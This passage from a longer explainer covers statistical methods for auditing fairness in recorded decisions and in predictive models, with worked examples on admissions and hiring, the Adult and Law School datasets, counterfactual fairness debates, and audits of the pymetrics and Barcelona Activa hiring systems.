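E[P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1) | A = 1] − E[P(Y = 1 | X, A = 0) | A = 0]

The inner probabilities now also condition on sex. If Y is independent of A given X, men and women with the same file have the same chance, so the two gaps are equal. Otherwise the gaps can differ a great deal.

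Two hypothetical schools each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, and X is an applicant's audition mark, either high or low. At the first school, 50 men and 50 women have high marks. The committee admits 45 men and 35 women with high marks, and 15 men and 5 women with low marks. At the second school, 60 men and 40 women have high marks, and the committee admits exactly those applicants.

| | Raw gap | Parity gap | Average gap at equal marks |
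|---|---|---|---|
| First school: marks women down | 20 points | 0 | 20 points |
| Second school: ignores sex | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |

At the first school, 80% of all applicants with high marks and 20% of those with low marks get in. Men and women have the same marks, so these rates average 50% for both groups and the parity gap is zero, although the committee discriminates against women at every mark. A causal analysis would usually estimate the quantity in the last column, which would equal the effect of sex with marks held fixed if nothing unrecorded interfered. Rudoler and colleagues contrast their criterion with this one, and leave A out of the inner probability because a person's group usually cannot be changed.

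The parity gap also depends on which columns are in the file. Suppose the first school starts recording whether applicants sang in a boys' or a girls' choir, and everyone sang in one. The features now reveal sex, the inner probabilities differ between men and women, and the parity gap rises from 0 to 20 points, even though the committee's decisions haven't changed.

A little algebra shows when this happens. Let π(X) be the share of men among people with features X, p the share of men overall, and δ(X) the difference in admission rates between men and women with features X. Then

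raw gap − parity gap = E[π(X)(1 − π(X))δ(X)] / (p(1 − p))

The right-hand side is zero if men and women with the same features fare equally well. It is also zero if the features reveal everyone's sex, no matter how differently men and women are treated.

The parity gap therefore probably does not describe the world in the sense that a process audit requires. P(Y = 1 | X) has the smallest average squared error of any score computed from X, and a flexible model would approach it given unlimited data. The parity gap is the demographic disparity in that ideal model's scores. It is more than a fact about one product, because no software vendor can influence it, but whoever chooses X can. Rudoler and colleagues suggest adding or removing features to reduce the bias "in an idealized model". That is sensible advice for someone designing a predictor, but removing a feature does not help the women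 whom the committee has already refused.

### Correcting a fitted model

Nobody knows the ideal score, so an auditor has to estimate it. The obvious method is to fit a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and compare the model's average scores for men and women. Any error in the model then directly affects the estimated gap.

Targeted learning is a set of statistical methods for removing most of that error. The auditor fits two models on the training part, one that predicts the outcome from X and one that predicts the group from X. On the remaining data, the auditor computes each person's residual, the recorded outcome minus the predicted probability. Each residual counts towards each group's average in proportion to the probability that someone with those features belongs to that group.

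Suppose the evaluation data contain 100 men and 100 women, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have high marks. The model gives everyone with a high mark a 70% chance of admission, but the school admitted 80 of them, so the residuals add up to 10 admissions. Six of these go to the men and 4 to the women, in proportion to their numbers in this group. The men's average rises by 6 percentage points and the women's by 4, which widens the estimated gap by 2 percentage points.

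Correcting each group's average with that group's own residuals would cancel out the predictions and leave each group's admission rate, so the auditor would again be measuring the raw gap.

The corrected estimate has a property called double robustness. Its main bias is proportional to the average product of the two models' errors, so the bias vanishes if either model is right. Rudoler and colleagues checked this on 1,000 simulated datasets per setting, with 2,000 people in each evaluation sample. When they supplied the true probabilities for one model and a badly specified formula for the other, about 95% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true gap. When both formulas were wrong, only 68% contained it with 500 training observations. Using 10,000 raised this only to 72%, because the bias stayed at about 1.6 percentage points.

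### One model or the population

An auditor assessing a particular model can treat its scores as given. The only uncertainty is whether the people in the evaluation sample are typical, so the interval for the model's gap can be narrow. That interval applies only to this model, though. If the school had kept a different sample of files, training would have produced a different model with a different gap.

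An interval for the population has to include this further uncertainty. In an earlier version of the paper, Rudoler and colleagues compared targeted learning with an ordinary t-test on a model's scores. The two methods gave nearly the same estimates of the gap, but the t-test's standard errors were much smaller. The interval for one model can also be centred on the wrong value for the population. A model trained on few files may have picked up a quirk of those files, and may score men higher even in a population with no parity gap. A narrow interval around that model's disparity would then be misleading about the population, even though it is correct about the model.

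Rudoler and colleagues compared the two kinds of interval in simulations. The targeted-learning intervals contained the population value more often than the fixed-model intervals, and they produced fewer detections of unfairness in populations that had none. In the check described above, when both formulas could represent the truth but had to be fitted, the targeted-learning intervals had coverage of only 92% with 500 training observations, but this reached 95% with 10,000.

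Rudoler and colleagues cite work by Huang and Hooker on audits of fixed insurance-pricing algorithms, where widening the interval to include irrelevant sampling variability can hide discrimination. An insurer that uses one pricing formula should not escape a finding of discrimination because a different sample might have produced a different formula.

### Incomes and the bar exam

The paper applies its estimators to two datasets widely used in fairness research. The first is a version of the Adult income data that Ding, Hardt and colleagues reconstructed in *Retiring Adult* (2021) from a 1994 US census survey. It covers 49,531 people. The outcome is an annual income above $50,000, and the groups are men and women. The second dataset covers 20,798 American law students. The outcome is passing the bar exam, which lawyers need to practise, and the groups are white and non-white students.

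The earlier version of the paper gives these estimates for the ideal score, with 95% intervals:

| | Adult: men minus women | Law School: white minus non-white |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 0.18 (0.17 to 0.19) | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.18) |

None of the intervals includes zero, so an unlucky sample is a poor explanation for the disparities. The parity gaps are also close to the raw gaps. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that 92.1% of the white law students and 72.3% of the others passed, a gap of 19.8 points. Its figures for the original Adult file imply that about 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000, although that file differs slightly from the reconstruction.

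By the formula above, the similarity could mean that men and women with the same features had similar chances of a high income. It could also mean that the features reveal sex, which they partly do in the Adult data, where anyone whose family relationship is "husband" is male. In the earlier version, Rudoler and colleagues found that relationship and marital status contributed most to the parity gap. Deleting those two columns might well shrink the gap, even though the people and their incomes would be the same.

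A model's gap can differ greatly from the gap in the data. Le Quy and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, to the Adult data, and it predicted a high income for men only 5.6 percentage points more often than for women. The gap was this small because the model missed about 70% of the high earners of each sex. On the Law School data, the same kind of model had a gap of 19 points.

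The confidence intervals also don't account for the choice of how to define Y. Ding and colleagues note that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, and the 89th among women. They varied the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000, trained a new model each time, and found that the size of the fairness violations varied substantially. A finding about who earned more than $50,000 is therefore a weak guide to pay in general. Using newer census data, they also found that larger datasets do not necessarily reduce disparities, which is what one would expect if the disparities came from the process and not from luck.

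### Equal opportunity, and the effect of a threshold

Equal opportunity is the half of equalized odds that concerns people with Y = 1. In the data version, the gap is the difference in average ideal score between men and women who did have high incomes:

E[P(Y = 1 | X) | Y = 1, A = 1] − E[P(Y = 1 | X) | Y = 1, A = 0]

Like equalized odds, this criterion is trivially met when the score is Y itself. A gap above zero can therefore reflect only how well X identifies high earners of each sex, and is not evidence that the labour market treated anyone unfairly.

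The table's estimate for the Adult data is 0.08, which means high-earning men would get ideal scores about 8 points higher than high-earning women, on average. An audit of one fitted model could give a different figure because it would leave out the residual correction.

That source of difference disappears once a threshold turns the scores into yes-or-no predictions. The thresholded estimate for the data is the fitted model's rate of positive predictions in each group, which a prediction audit of that model would also report. The estimate has no residual correction, because a small error in a score usually doesn't change which side of the threshold someone falls on. If the model gives a woman a 70% chance and the true figure is 74%, both are above a cutoff of 50%, so the prediction is the same.

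The two thresholded estimates therefore coincide by construction, so their agreement is not evidence that the model is accurate. The reasoning can also fail if many people have scores close to the cutoff, where a small error changes the prediction. Rudoler and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the intervals are valid if few people have scores that close and the scores are accurate enough for everyone. In the earlier version, the thresholded equal-opportunity gap on the Adult data was 0.11, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.36, so there may be no gap.

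### When sex adds nothing to the file

Conditional mutual information measures how much knowing someone's group would help to predict the outcome once X is known. It is the average, over everyone, of

log [ P(A, Y | X) / ( P(A | X) P(Y | X) ) ]

Conditional mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Y and A are independent given X. It is zero at the second invented school because an applicant's mark determines the decision. The parity gap there is still 20 points, because more men than women have high marks. Parity can therefore fail badly while conditional mutual information is zero, whenever the disparity comes entirely from differences in the features.

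In the earlier version of the paper, the estimates for both Adult and Law School round to zero, and Rudoler and colleagues concluded that income and sex were conditionally independent in the Adult data. That conclusion is too strong. At the first invented school, where women are 20 points less likely than men to be admitted at every mark, conditional mutual information is only about 0.03 (using natural logarithms). With a 7-point difference, it would round to 0.00. And when a feature such as "husband" reveals a person's sex, learning their sex adds no information, however much it affected their career.

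Values near zero are also hard to estimate. The usual theory of confidence intervals does not hold at exact independence, and the earlier estimates came out slightly negative, although the true quantity cannot be. The revised version uses an estimator that cannot go below zero. In two simulations with exact independence, its intervals contained the true value 97% and 100% of the time, compared with 3% and 0% for a simpler correction. In one of the simulations, though, a test based on the new estimator still wrongly rejected independence in 9% of runs.

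Rudoler and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators also handle only two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, can do badly in small samples, and don't show how to correct an unfairness once it is found. They add that satisfying a mathematical definition is a small success in the wider context of a decision. They present the data audit as a complement to an audit of the model. The data audit can show whether a model's disparity is likely to return each time someone retrains the model on data from the same source.

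### How often an audit is wrong

Rudoler and colleagues could count their false detections because they had built the populations themselves and knew the true gaps. An auditor who flags 30 of 200 real employers doesn't know the true gaps, so they cannot tell how many of the 30 were flagged wrongly, even after collecting more records from each.

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) tests an audit on simulated cities, some with a fair decision system and some with an unfair one. The paper is about algorithmic decisions, but the audit uses recorded outcomes, so it could also be applied to a committee's decisions. The audit removes the part of each person's recorded merit that location explains, then matches people whose remaining merit is similar. A pair counts against the system if only one of the two gets the bad outcome and that person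 lives where the protected group is more concentrated. Some such pairs arise by chance even in a city with a fair system, so an auditor has to know what score a fair system would produce in the city being audited.

In a typical city of 800 people, bad outcomes also clustered in certain areas for reasons unrelated to the protected group, such as a weak local job market. In some cities these areas happened to overlap with the group's neighbourhoods. An audit that assumed outcomes in a fair city depend on merit alone flagged 15.9% of the fair cities, against a target of 5%. When given the true probabilities for a fair city, which no real auditor has, it flagged 5.3%.

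In a further run, the merit-only audit flagged fair cities more often as the sample grew, from 11.0% of them with 400 residents to 16.4% with 800 and 21.4% with 1,600. A larger sample reduces the role of luck, but it also makes it easier to detect that a city differs from the auditor's idea of a fair one, even when that idea is wrong.

A threshold calibrated on other cities was no safer. Jafta and colleagues set one to flag 5% of fair cities without clustering, then applied it to fair cities with clustering. It flagged 21.0% of them when the audit used each area's true composition and people's true merit, and 9.2% when it used estimates of both. Recalibrating the audit for each city lowered these rates to 6.2% and 3.4%. In one pair of cities, the original threshold flagged the fair system but not the unfair one, while the recalibrated audit classified both correctly.

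Recalibration still requires someone to decide how much geographical variation a fair system may show. An auditor who allows none will mistake ordinary local differences for discrimination, while allowing very fine local patterns makes discrimination look like ordinary variation. In one set of simulations, moving from a fairly coarse to a finer allowance cut the share of unfair cities detected from 46.6% to 14.6%. Jafta and colleagues argue that the outcome data cannot settle this choice and that a regulator should make it before anyone looks at the data. Even with a reasonable choice, the version of the audit that a real auditor could carry out detected only about one in five unfair cities, so passing it is weak evidence that a city's system is fair.

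## What a prediction audit takes for granted

Auditing recorded outcomes requires some idea of what a fair process would have produced. An auditor of predictions often uses the records as the standard instead, and counts a disagreement between the model and the label as the model's error. Tang and colleagues argue that this commits the auditor to a view about the label.

### The clean-data argument

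Their reasoning has two premises. The first is that people judge a predictor by how closely its output agrees with the recorded Y. The second is that if Y contains discrimination, close agreement is undesirable, even when the designer adds a fairness constraint. They conclude that anyone who trains a "fair" predictor on the data assumes, knowingly or not, that the data are "clean", meaning that the process behind Y has passed its own audit.

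Tang and colleagues propose a process audit first and a prediction audit second, so that no one makes this assumption blindly, though the second audit can start before the first is finished. They also grant that a designer enforces equalized odds with the same code whether or not the old committees discriminated, though the result means something different in each case.

"Clean" is defined relative to whichever fairness notion the practitioner favours. If that notion is equalized odds, every dataset is clean, because Y trivially satisfies equalized odds when treated as its own prediction. The auditor must therefore judge Y by a different criterion from the one applied to Ŷ, such as one of the causal criteria for recorded outcomes.

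The second premise is plausible when Y is a past decision. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, doubts that anyone who believes past admissions were biased should train a model to imitate them, even in a fairer form. The premise is less obvious when Y is an event such as loan default. Suppose local prejudice makes a shop more likely to fail if its owner belongs to a minority. A forecast that ignores this will be wrong, and the owner will be left with the debt if the shop fails. Silva raises this problem and suggests that public funds or tax incentives for banks could spread the cost of failure, so that lenders need not turn such applicants away. Silva would still use the ordinary forecast to screen out extreme cases. Agreement with an unfair Y can therefore be worth having, depending on how the lender uses the forecast.

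### Which criteria depend on Y

The first premise fits calibration best. If people with score s have Y = 1 with frequency s in every group, averaging over the scores gives

E[S | A = a] = P(Y = 1 | A = a)

A calibrated score therefore reproduces the whole gap in Y. At the music school, where committees admitted 40% of the women and 60% of the men, every calibrated score averages 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men. A designer who narrows the gap between these averages makes the score miscalibrated for at least one group.

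Equalized odds is looser. Let t be the share of admitted applicants whom the model recommends, and f the share of refused applicants whom it recommends, with both the same for men and women. Then

gap in Ŷ = (t − f) × gap in Y

The model that recommended 38 women and 52 men had t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, so it reproduced 0.7 of the 20-point gap, or 14 points. A coin toss has t = f, so it reproduces none of the gap. It also satisfies equalized odds, so this criterion alone does not favour agreement with Y. But designers also want accuracy, and t − f rises as the model becomes more accurate, until a model that matches Y perfectly reproduces the full gap. Y also determines whom the auditor compares. If a committee wrongly refused some women, the auditor compares them with the men it rightly refused, and the model can reject both groups at the same rate without violating the criterion.

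Demographic parity is defined without Y, so a perfect copy of the old admissions would violate it. Tang and colleagues count this as a drawback, because the criterion rules out the perfect predictor even when nobody objects to the difference in Y. The first premise is therefore false for demographic parity. The labels still affect the recommendations through training, because the criterion fixes how many women the model recommends but not which ones. If the committees favoured women from fee-paying schools, a model trained on their decisions may recommend those women first and still satisfy parity.

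*Individual fairness* requires similar predictions for similar people. Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors expressed it with two distances, one between people (D) and one between predictions (d):

d(h(a, x), h(a′, x′)) ≤ L · D((a, x), (a′, x′))

Here h is the model and L is a constant that limits how fast predictions may change. If D is the difference in audition marks and L is 0.02, two applicants three marks apart may have scores at most 0.06 apart. (The criterion suits scores better than yes-or-no predictions, since a cutoff gives opposite results to applicants who are one mark apart on either side of it.)

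This rule doesn't use Y either, but it depends on the choice of D. If the committees marked women's playing down, a distance based on marks puts a woman too far from an equally good man, and the model can give her a lower score without breaking the rule. The auditor is relying on unbiased features instead of unbiased labels. If the auditor learns D from past admissions, the audit depends on the labels as well.

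Passing a criterion that refers to Y is evidence of fair treatment only if Y is an acceptable standard for the purpose at hand. Failing one is evidence of unfair treatment only under the same condition. For example, a model that corrects for the committees' bias will disagree with their decisions more often for women than for men, and may fail equalized odds for that reason. Criteria that don't refer to Y need other assumptions, such as that equal rates are appropriate or that the chosen distance is fair.

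The argument is just as strong against anyone who wants both fairness and accuracy. Researchers often report a "trade-off" in which a fairness constraint makes a model less accurate, but the lost accuracy matters only if the labels were worth matching.

### A criterion that allows for a tainted Y

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposes a criterion for predictions that is meant to work even when the labels reflect historical bias. The criterion applies to Ŷ, and Tang and colleagues later restated it for Y.

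Counterfactual fairness requires that, given what the designer knows about a person, the model would be just as likely to make any given prediction if that person had belonged to another group. The causal model behind this definition includes the protected attribute A, the other observed features X and the unobserved background factors U, but not the outcome Y.

A predictor meets the criterion if it uses only variables that A does not affect. Few recorded features qualify, so Kusner and colleagues infer U from A and X, then train the model on U. For the woman who scored 68 at her audition, U consists of her one extra year of lessons and her 3 extra marks. A model that used only those two facts would make the same prediction for her if she were a man.

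A designer may need to know a person's sex or race to make fair predictions about them. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge that group. If the insurer also knows a driver's race, it can account for the group's preference for red cars and estimate aggression better. In a linear model, using race and colour together is equivalent to using aggression. Removing race from the inputs therefore makes the prices less fair.

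Unlike equalized odds, counterfactual fairness can rule out a perfect prediction. If prejudiced employers make members of one group more likely to lose their jobs and so to default on loans, a model that predicts every default correctly violates the criterion. The designer still fits the model to the outcome Y, but may use only information that does not depend on the protected attribute A. If the causal model is right, this removes the influence of A from the predictions, but it does not remove other biases, such as a committee's preference for one style of playing over another.

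### Reusing the graph for Y

To apply the criterion, an auditor needs a causal graph that includes the prediction. People who know a field can usually draw one for Y, and it is tempting to write Ŷ in its place. Tang and colleagues show the problem with their basketball example, where Y is the points a player scores in a season:

sex → height → position → Y

Suppose a regression predicts the points from all three recorded features. Its graph has arrows into Ŷ from sex, height and position, because all three are inputs. With unlimited data and the right equation, the regression would give sex and height no weight, since position determines points, and their arrows would disappear. But real data are limited, and if the file records position only as guard, forward or centre, height may also carry information about a player's exact role, which the regression will use.

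Tang and colleagues describe four strategies for an auditor who wants to check such predictions for counterfactual fairness and learn where any discrimination comes from.

The auditor could draw the chain for Y and replace Y with Ŷ without learning that a regression made the predictions. The graph then omits the direct arrows from sex and height to the prediction. Suppose the regression adds 30 points for being male. If a woman would have played the same position as a man, her counterfactual prediction should be 30 points higher, but on this graph sex can affect the prediction only through position, so the auditor finds no change. Tang and colleagues say this strategy is not uncommon and cite *Counterfactual Fairness* as an example.

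The same substitution might happen to produce the right graph. If the predictions come from a model that infers points by following the chain, Ŷ depends on sex only through height and position. But the auditor and the designer may still have used different equations. If one assumed that the chance of playing centre rises steadily with height and the other assumed that it jumps sharply at two metres, they would disagree about what would happen to a particular player.

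Another auditor might start from a graph of the world as they think it should be, with height and position both affecting points directly, and then replace Y with Ŷ. If a regression made the predictions, this graph describes neither the actual world nor the actual model.

The remaining strategy is to find out that the model is a regression and draw an arrow from every input to Ŷ, which gives a correct graph. Tang and colleagues object that only the process behind Y reflects what happens in the real world, and that insight into this process is the main reason to use a causal criterion. Their objection holds if the auditor wants to know why women score fewer points, but it is weaker if the auditor wants to know whether the model lowers its prediction because a player is female, since the arrows into Ŷ are then what matter.

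Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes an audit of this narrower kind. The auditor resets a person's protected attributes and close proxies to a privileged baseline, leaves the features that count as merit unchanged, and runs the model again. This takes two queries per decision and no causal model, and Barach makes no claim about real-world causation. Barach tested the method on classifiers trained for the study, not on a commercial product. In a classifier trained on the COMPAS data, resetting race changed 2.7% of the decisions. Correcting those decisions raised the rate of favourable decisions for black defendants from 64.5% of the rate for white defendants to only 70.3%. The rest of the gap came through features such as prior offences, which the method holds fixed. Someone would have to audit the process behind those features to learn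 whether they should count as merit.

### Is the graph necessary at all?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is essentially equivalent to demographic parity, a much simpler criterion, and offer a theorem for each direction. If they are right, the choice of causal graph would hardly matter.

They first argue that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. Such a predictor depends on U, which is independent of A, so its predictions have the same distribution in every group. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, treat its output as the estimate of U, and define a new predictor that returns that estimate. Since the output has the same distribution in every group, the supposed U is independent of A, as required. Changing A while holding U fixed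 does not change the prediction, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

Rosenblatt and Witter also ran experiments on data about law students, health care and loans. Two simple methods that impose parity did better on fairness, accuracy and speed than three algorithms meant to achieve counterfactual fairness. One of the simple methods shifts and rescales each group's predictions to a common mean and spread. However, one of the three algorithms only deleted the protected attributes from the inputs. Kusner and colleagues had set out to replace that approach, as the red cars example shows.

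Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, replies that neither criterion implies the other. Silva accepts the first theorem in the simplest case, where nothing else links A to the information that the predictor uses. The theorem fails when there is another link, such as when country of birth influences the religion of the music school's applicants. Religion does not affect country of birth, so a model that uses only country of birth is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, but it can still recommend members of one religion more often than members of another.

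Silva argues against the converse with a model that scores people by how many standard deviations they are above their own group's average. Suppose girls' audition marks average 60 and boys' 70, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The scores have the same distribution for both sexes, so parity holds. A girl with a mark of 70 gets a score of 1. Her score as a boy depends on the correlation between the marks people get as girls and the marks they would get as boys. If the correlation is perfect, she would have a mark of 80 and again score 1. If it is 0.5, her expected score as a boy is only 0.5, and her actual score could be far from that. Nobody auditions both as a girl and as a boy, so the correlation can't be estimated from data, and Silva points out that an experiment wouldn't help.

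Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they build a causal model of their own choice, and that earlier work had shown parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone specifies the model. Their second theorem may therefore be true as they word it. But they choose the model to fit the predictor, and an auditor cannot learn from it how applicants got their marks. Silva calls this reification, the mistake of treating a mathematical construct as a real cause. The first theorem is useful in practice because, where its conditions hold, an auditor who finds a disparity in the predictions can conclude that they are not counterfactually fair, even without knowing any of the equations.

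### A rule for selecting information

Silva describes counterfactual fairness as a way of choosing which information in X a predictor may use. It blocks the paths from A into X but not those from A into Y. It does not require accuracy, so a predictor that decides by coin toss satisfies it.

Silva defends this reading against an example in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, in which women and men do the same job. One sex produces one unit less on average, but the employer pays that sex one unit more for the same output. The two effects cancel, so salaries pass a counterfactual test even though pay depends directly on sex. *Causal Fairness Analysis* treats this as a weakness of the test. Silva answers that the example contains no prediction, and that diagnosing an existing outcome was "a task which we did not aim at". A counterfactually fair predictor of salary would use only the part of a worker's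 output that sex does not explain.

This reading answers most of the charge that Tang and colleagues bring, although Silva was replying to other critics. The causal model in the original definition leaves out Y, so it has no arrows into Y that could be reused for the predictor. Designers who build a predictor from U know what goes into it. Kusner and colleagues criticise an example in a textbook by Pearl and his co-authors for conflating the predictor with the outcome. The charge still holds against an outside auditor who tests a vendor's model on a graph drawn for Y, however the definition was meant to be used. Silva also in effect concedes that the criterion cannot trace the source of discrimination in Y, since it was never meant to.

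A designer who follows Silva needs a correct account of how A affects X, but does not need clean labels. Producing that account takes a substantial inquiry into the data-generating process. It also requires assumptions that no evidence can test, such as how a girl's mark correlates with the mark she would have received as a boy.

### Auditing recommendations for jobs

Audits of systems in use usually need far less theory. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied recommendations by pymetrics, which screens job applicants for employers. The data cover about 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

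Applicants play 12 or 16 online games, which measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores every applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. Applicants it does not recommend are unlikely to get any further.

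Bommasani and colleagues first calculated the share of applicants in each racial group whom the models recommended, using only people who had reported their race. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate gives cause for concern if it is below 80% of the rate for the most selected group. All of these rates are above that threshold.

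They then repeated the calculation for each position with at least 30 applicants of known race, because American guidelines judge discrimination job by job. A position counted as having an adverse impact if a group's rate was below four-fifths of the highest rate and the difference was statistically significant. Suppose a model recommends 120 of 200 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, which are rates of 60% and 45%. The ratio is 0.75, and the difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96. If the model instead recommends 24 of 40 white applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is the same but the difference is only 1.1 standard errors, so the position does not count.

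Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some differences by chance, so the researchers also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 47 of 883 (5.3%) on Asian applicants. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to the affected positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded at this stage.

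The researchers also tracked applicants across employers. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than one would expect if the models' decisions were independent. They then had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which is possible because the same games always produce the same score. Everyone in the sample got a recommendation from at least 52 models.

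This audit is a version of demographic parity and does not use Y, so Bommasani and colleagues did not need clean labels to establish the disparities. For the same reason, their results cannot show whether an employer had discriminated earlier. The positive labels record who held the job when pymetrics trained the model, and that depends on whom the employer had hired, who had stayed, and whom the employer picked as examples.

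Two employers' models could both produce a ratio of 0.75 for different reasons. One employer may have spent years turning away good Black applicants, so its model learned a style of play more common among the white employees it hired instead. The other may have hired without discriminating, but the games measure some habit that differs between groups and has no bearing on the job. A third employer might have discriminated as badly as the first and still have a ratio near 1, because pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from its models before clients use them. An auditor would need the employers' old applications and hiring decisions to tell them apart. The researchers had data on applicants and recommendations, but could not see how pymetrics had developed the models. They also had no independent measure of applicants' ability and did not know how managers had used the recommendations.

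Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, looked beyond the software used at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, where staff search a vendor's platform and draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for mid-salary jobs the agency shortlisted women at 79% of the rate for men. The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. Comparing selection rates among the recorded candidates would not have revealed this absence.

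Even this wider audit could not assign responsibility for the disparities. The vendor does not disclose how its platform matches people to jobs, and the agency's staff keep no record of their search terms or of why they leave someone off a shortlist. The agency also does not systematically track what employers do with the shortlists, so its records cannot reliably show whether those employers chose fairly.

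## Fair outcomes, unfair predictions

Neither the pymetrics study nor the Barcelona audit could establish how much of a gap came from employers' past conduct and how much from the software. In theory, one can separate the two by comparing real models with a model that adds nothing to the gap.

### When the two audits must agree

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that under certain causal assumptions, A has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects on the best possible probability score as on the outcome Y. If these assumptions hold, an auditor of Y and an auditor of that score must reach the same verdict on each effect.

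The assumptions are that the protected attribute A has two values and that it does not affect background variables Z, such as age, though it may be correlated with them. A may affect the mediators W, such as education, and A, Z and W may all affect Y. The last assumption is that no unrecorded factor influences more than one of the variables, except for whatever links A to Z.

The score has to use everything on file:

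S = P(Y = 1 | A = a, Z = z, W = w)

Each person's score is then the rate at which Y = 1 among people with the same values of A, Z and W. This is the ideal score from the parity gap, with A added as an input.

Because no unrecorded factor interferes, the proof can replace the rate we would see if we gave people certain values with the rate among people who already have them. Each causal effect is a difference between weighted averages of these rates. The weights are how common each combination of values would be in a hypothetical case, such as one where women kept their own training but committees treated them as men. These weights are the same whether we average outcomes or scores, so the effects are the same too.

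One of the invented music schools from earlier penalizes women. It admits 90% of men and 70% of women with high audition marks, and 30% of men and 10% of women with low marks. The ideal score for each applicant equals the admission rate for their sex and mark. If an applicant changes "female" to "male" on the form and her mark stays the same, her chance of admission and her score both rise by 20 percentage points.

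If the designer leaves sex out of the inputs, the agreement no longer holds. Sex has no direct effect on a score based on marks alone, and there is no gap between the averages, which is why this school's parity gap was zero.

The overall gap in the ideal score matches the gap in outcomes as long as A is among the inputs. If 60% of men got in, the ideal score averages 0.6 for men, whatever the file omits. The causal assumptions are needed for the gaps to match along each separate route. Suppose the women who apply to a department are stronger than the men in some ability the file doesn't record, and the committee holds women to a higher standard that exactly cancels this advantage. Men and women with the same file then get in equally often, so the ideal score gives them the same value. But a woman with the same ability would have had a better chance as a man, so sex directly affects the outcome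 but not the score.

Actual scores also fall short of the ideal score, so Plecko and Bareinboim add a term on each route for the difference between A's effect on the actual score and its effect on the ideal score.

### Cutting a score at a threshold

Even the ideal score can produce a large gap once someone turns it into yes-or-no predictions. In an example from Plecko and Bareinboim, a company hired 49% of the women who applied and 51% of the men, and its records contain no other information about the applicants. The ideal score is therefore 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company then hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

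To measure what the threshold adds, Plecko and Bareinboim define the *margin complement*, M, as the prediction minus the score. With a threshold t,

M = Ŷ − S, where Ŷ = 1 if S ≥ t and 0 otherwise

M is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. Men and women differ by 0.98 in M and 0.02 in S, which add up to the whole gap of 1. An auditor can split the effect on the predictions along each causal route, direct or indirect, in the same way, into a part that comes from the score and a part that the threshold adds. If the score is ideal and the causal assumptions hold, the part from the score is the effect on Y.

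The company gains almost no accuracy from this rule. With equal numbers of men and women, hiring all the men and no women matches 51% of the earlier decisions, while rejecting everyone matches 50%. Hiring only the men is still the most accurate rule available, so a designer who looks only at accuracy will choose it.

A model can do the same without using sex as an input. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a model uses applicants' degrees to predict who will pass a hiring test. Mathematics graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%. Since 80% of the men studied mathematics and 80% of the women studied statistics, 50.6% of men and 49.4% of women pass, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. The most accurate yes-or-no rule predicts that every mathematics graduate will pass and every statistics graduate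 will fail, so the gap in predicted pass rates is 60 points.

We can see why the gap grows from a short formula. Let q₁ be the share of people with a positive prediction who have Y = 1, and q₀ the share among people with a negative prediction. If both shares are the same for men and women, then

gap in Y = (q₁ − q₀) × gap in Ŷ

Here q₁ − q₀ is 0.02, so the gap in predictions is 50 times the gap in outcomes. Ashurst and colleagues prove that when yes-or-no predictions meet this condition, called *sufficiency*, their gap is never smaller than the gap in outcomes. Equalized odds, by contrast, prevents the gap in predictions from being larger than the gap in outcomes, as the formula in the last section implies.

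A threshold can also shrink an effect. Plecko and Bareinboim extend their hiring example by recording whether each applicant has a PhD. To put numbers on their equations, suppose half of the women and 70% of the men have one. The company hired 10% of women without a PhD and 60% of women with one, and the rates for men were 15% and 65%. Overall, it hired 35% of women and 50% of men. Of this 15-point gap, 5 points are a direct effect of sex and 10 come through the PhD. If the company applies a threshold of one half to these rates, it hires everyone with a PhD and nobody else. The direct effect disappears because the extra 5 points don't move any man across the threshold, but the indirect effect doubles to 20 points.

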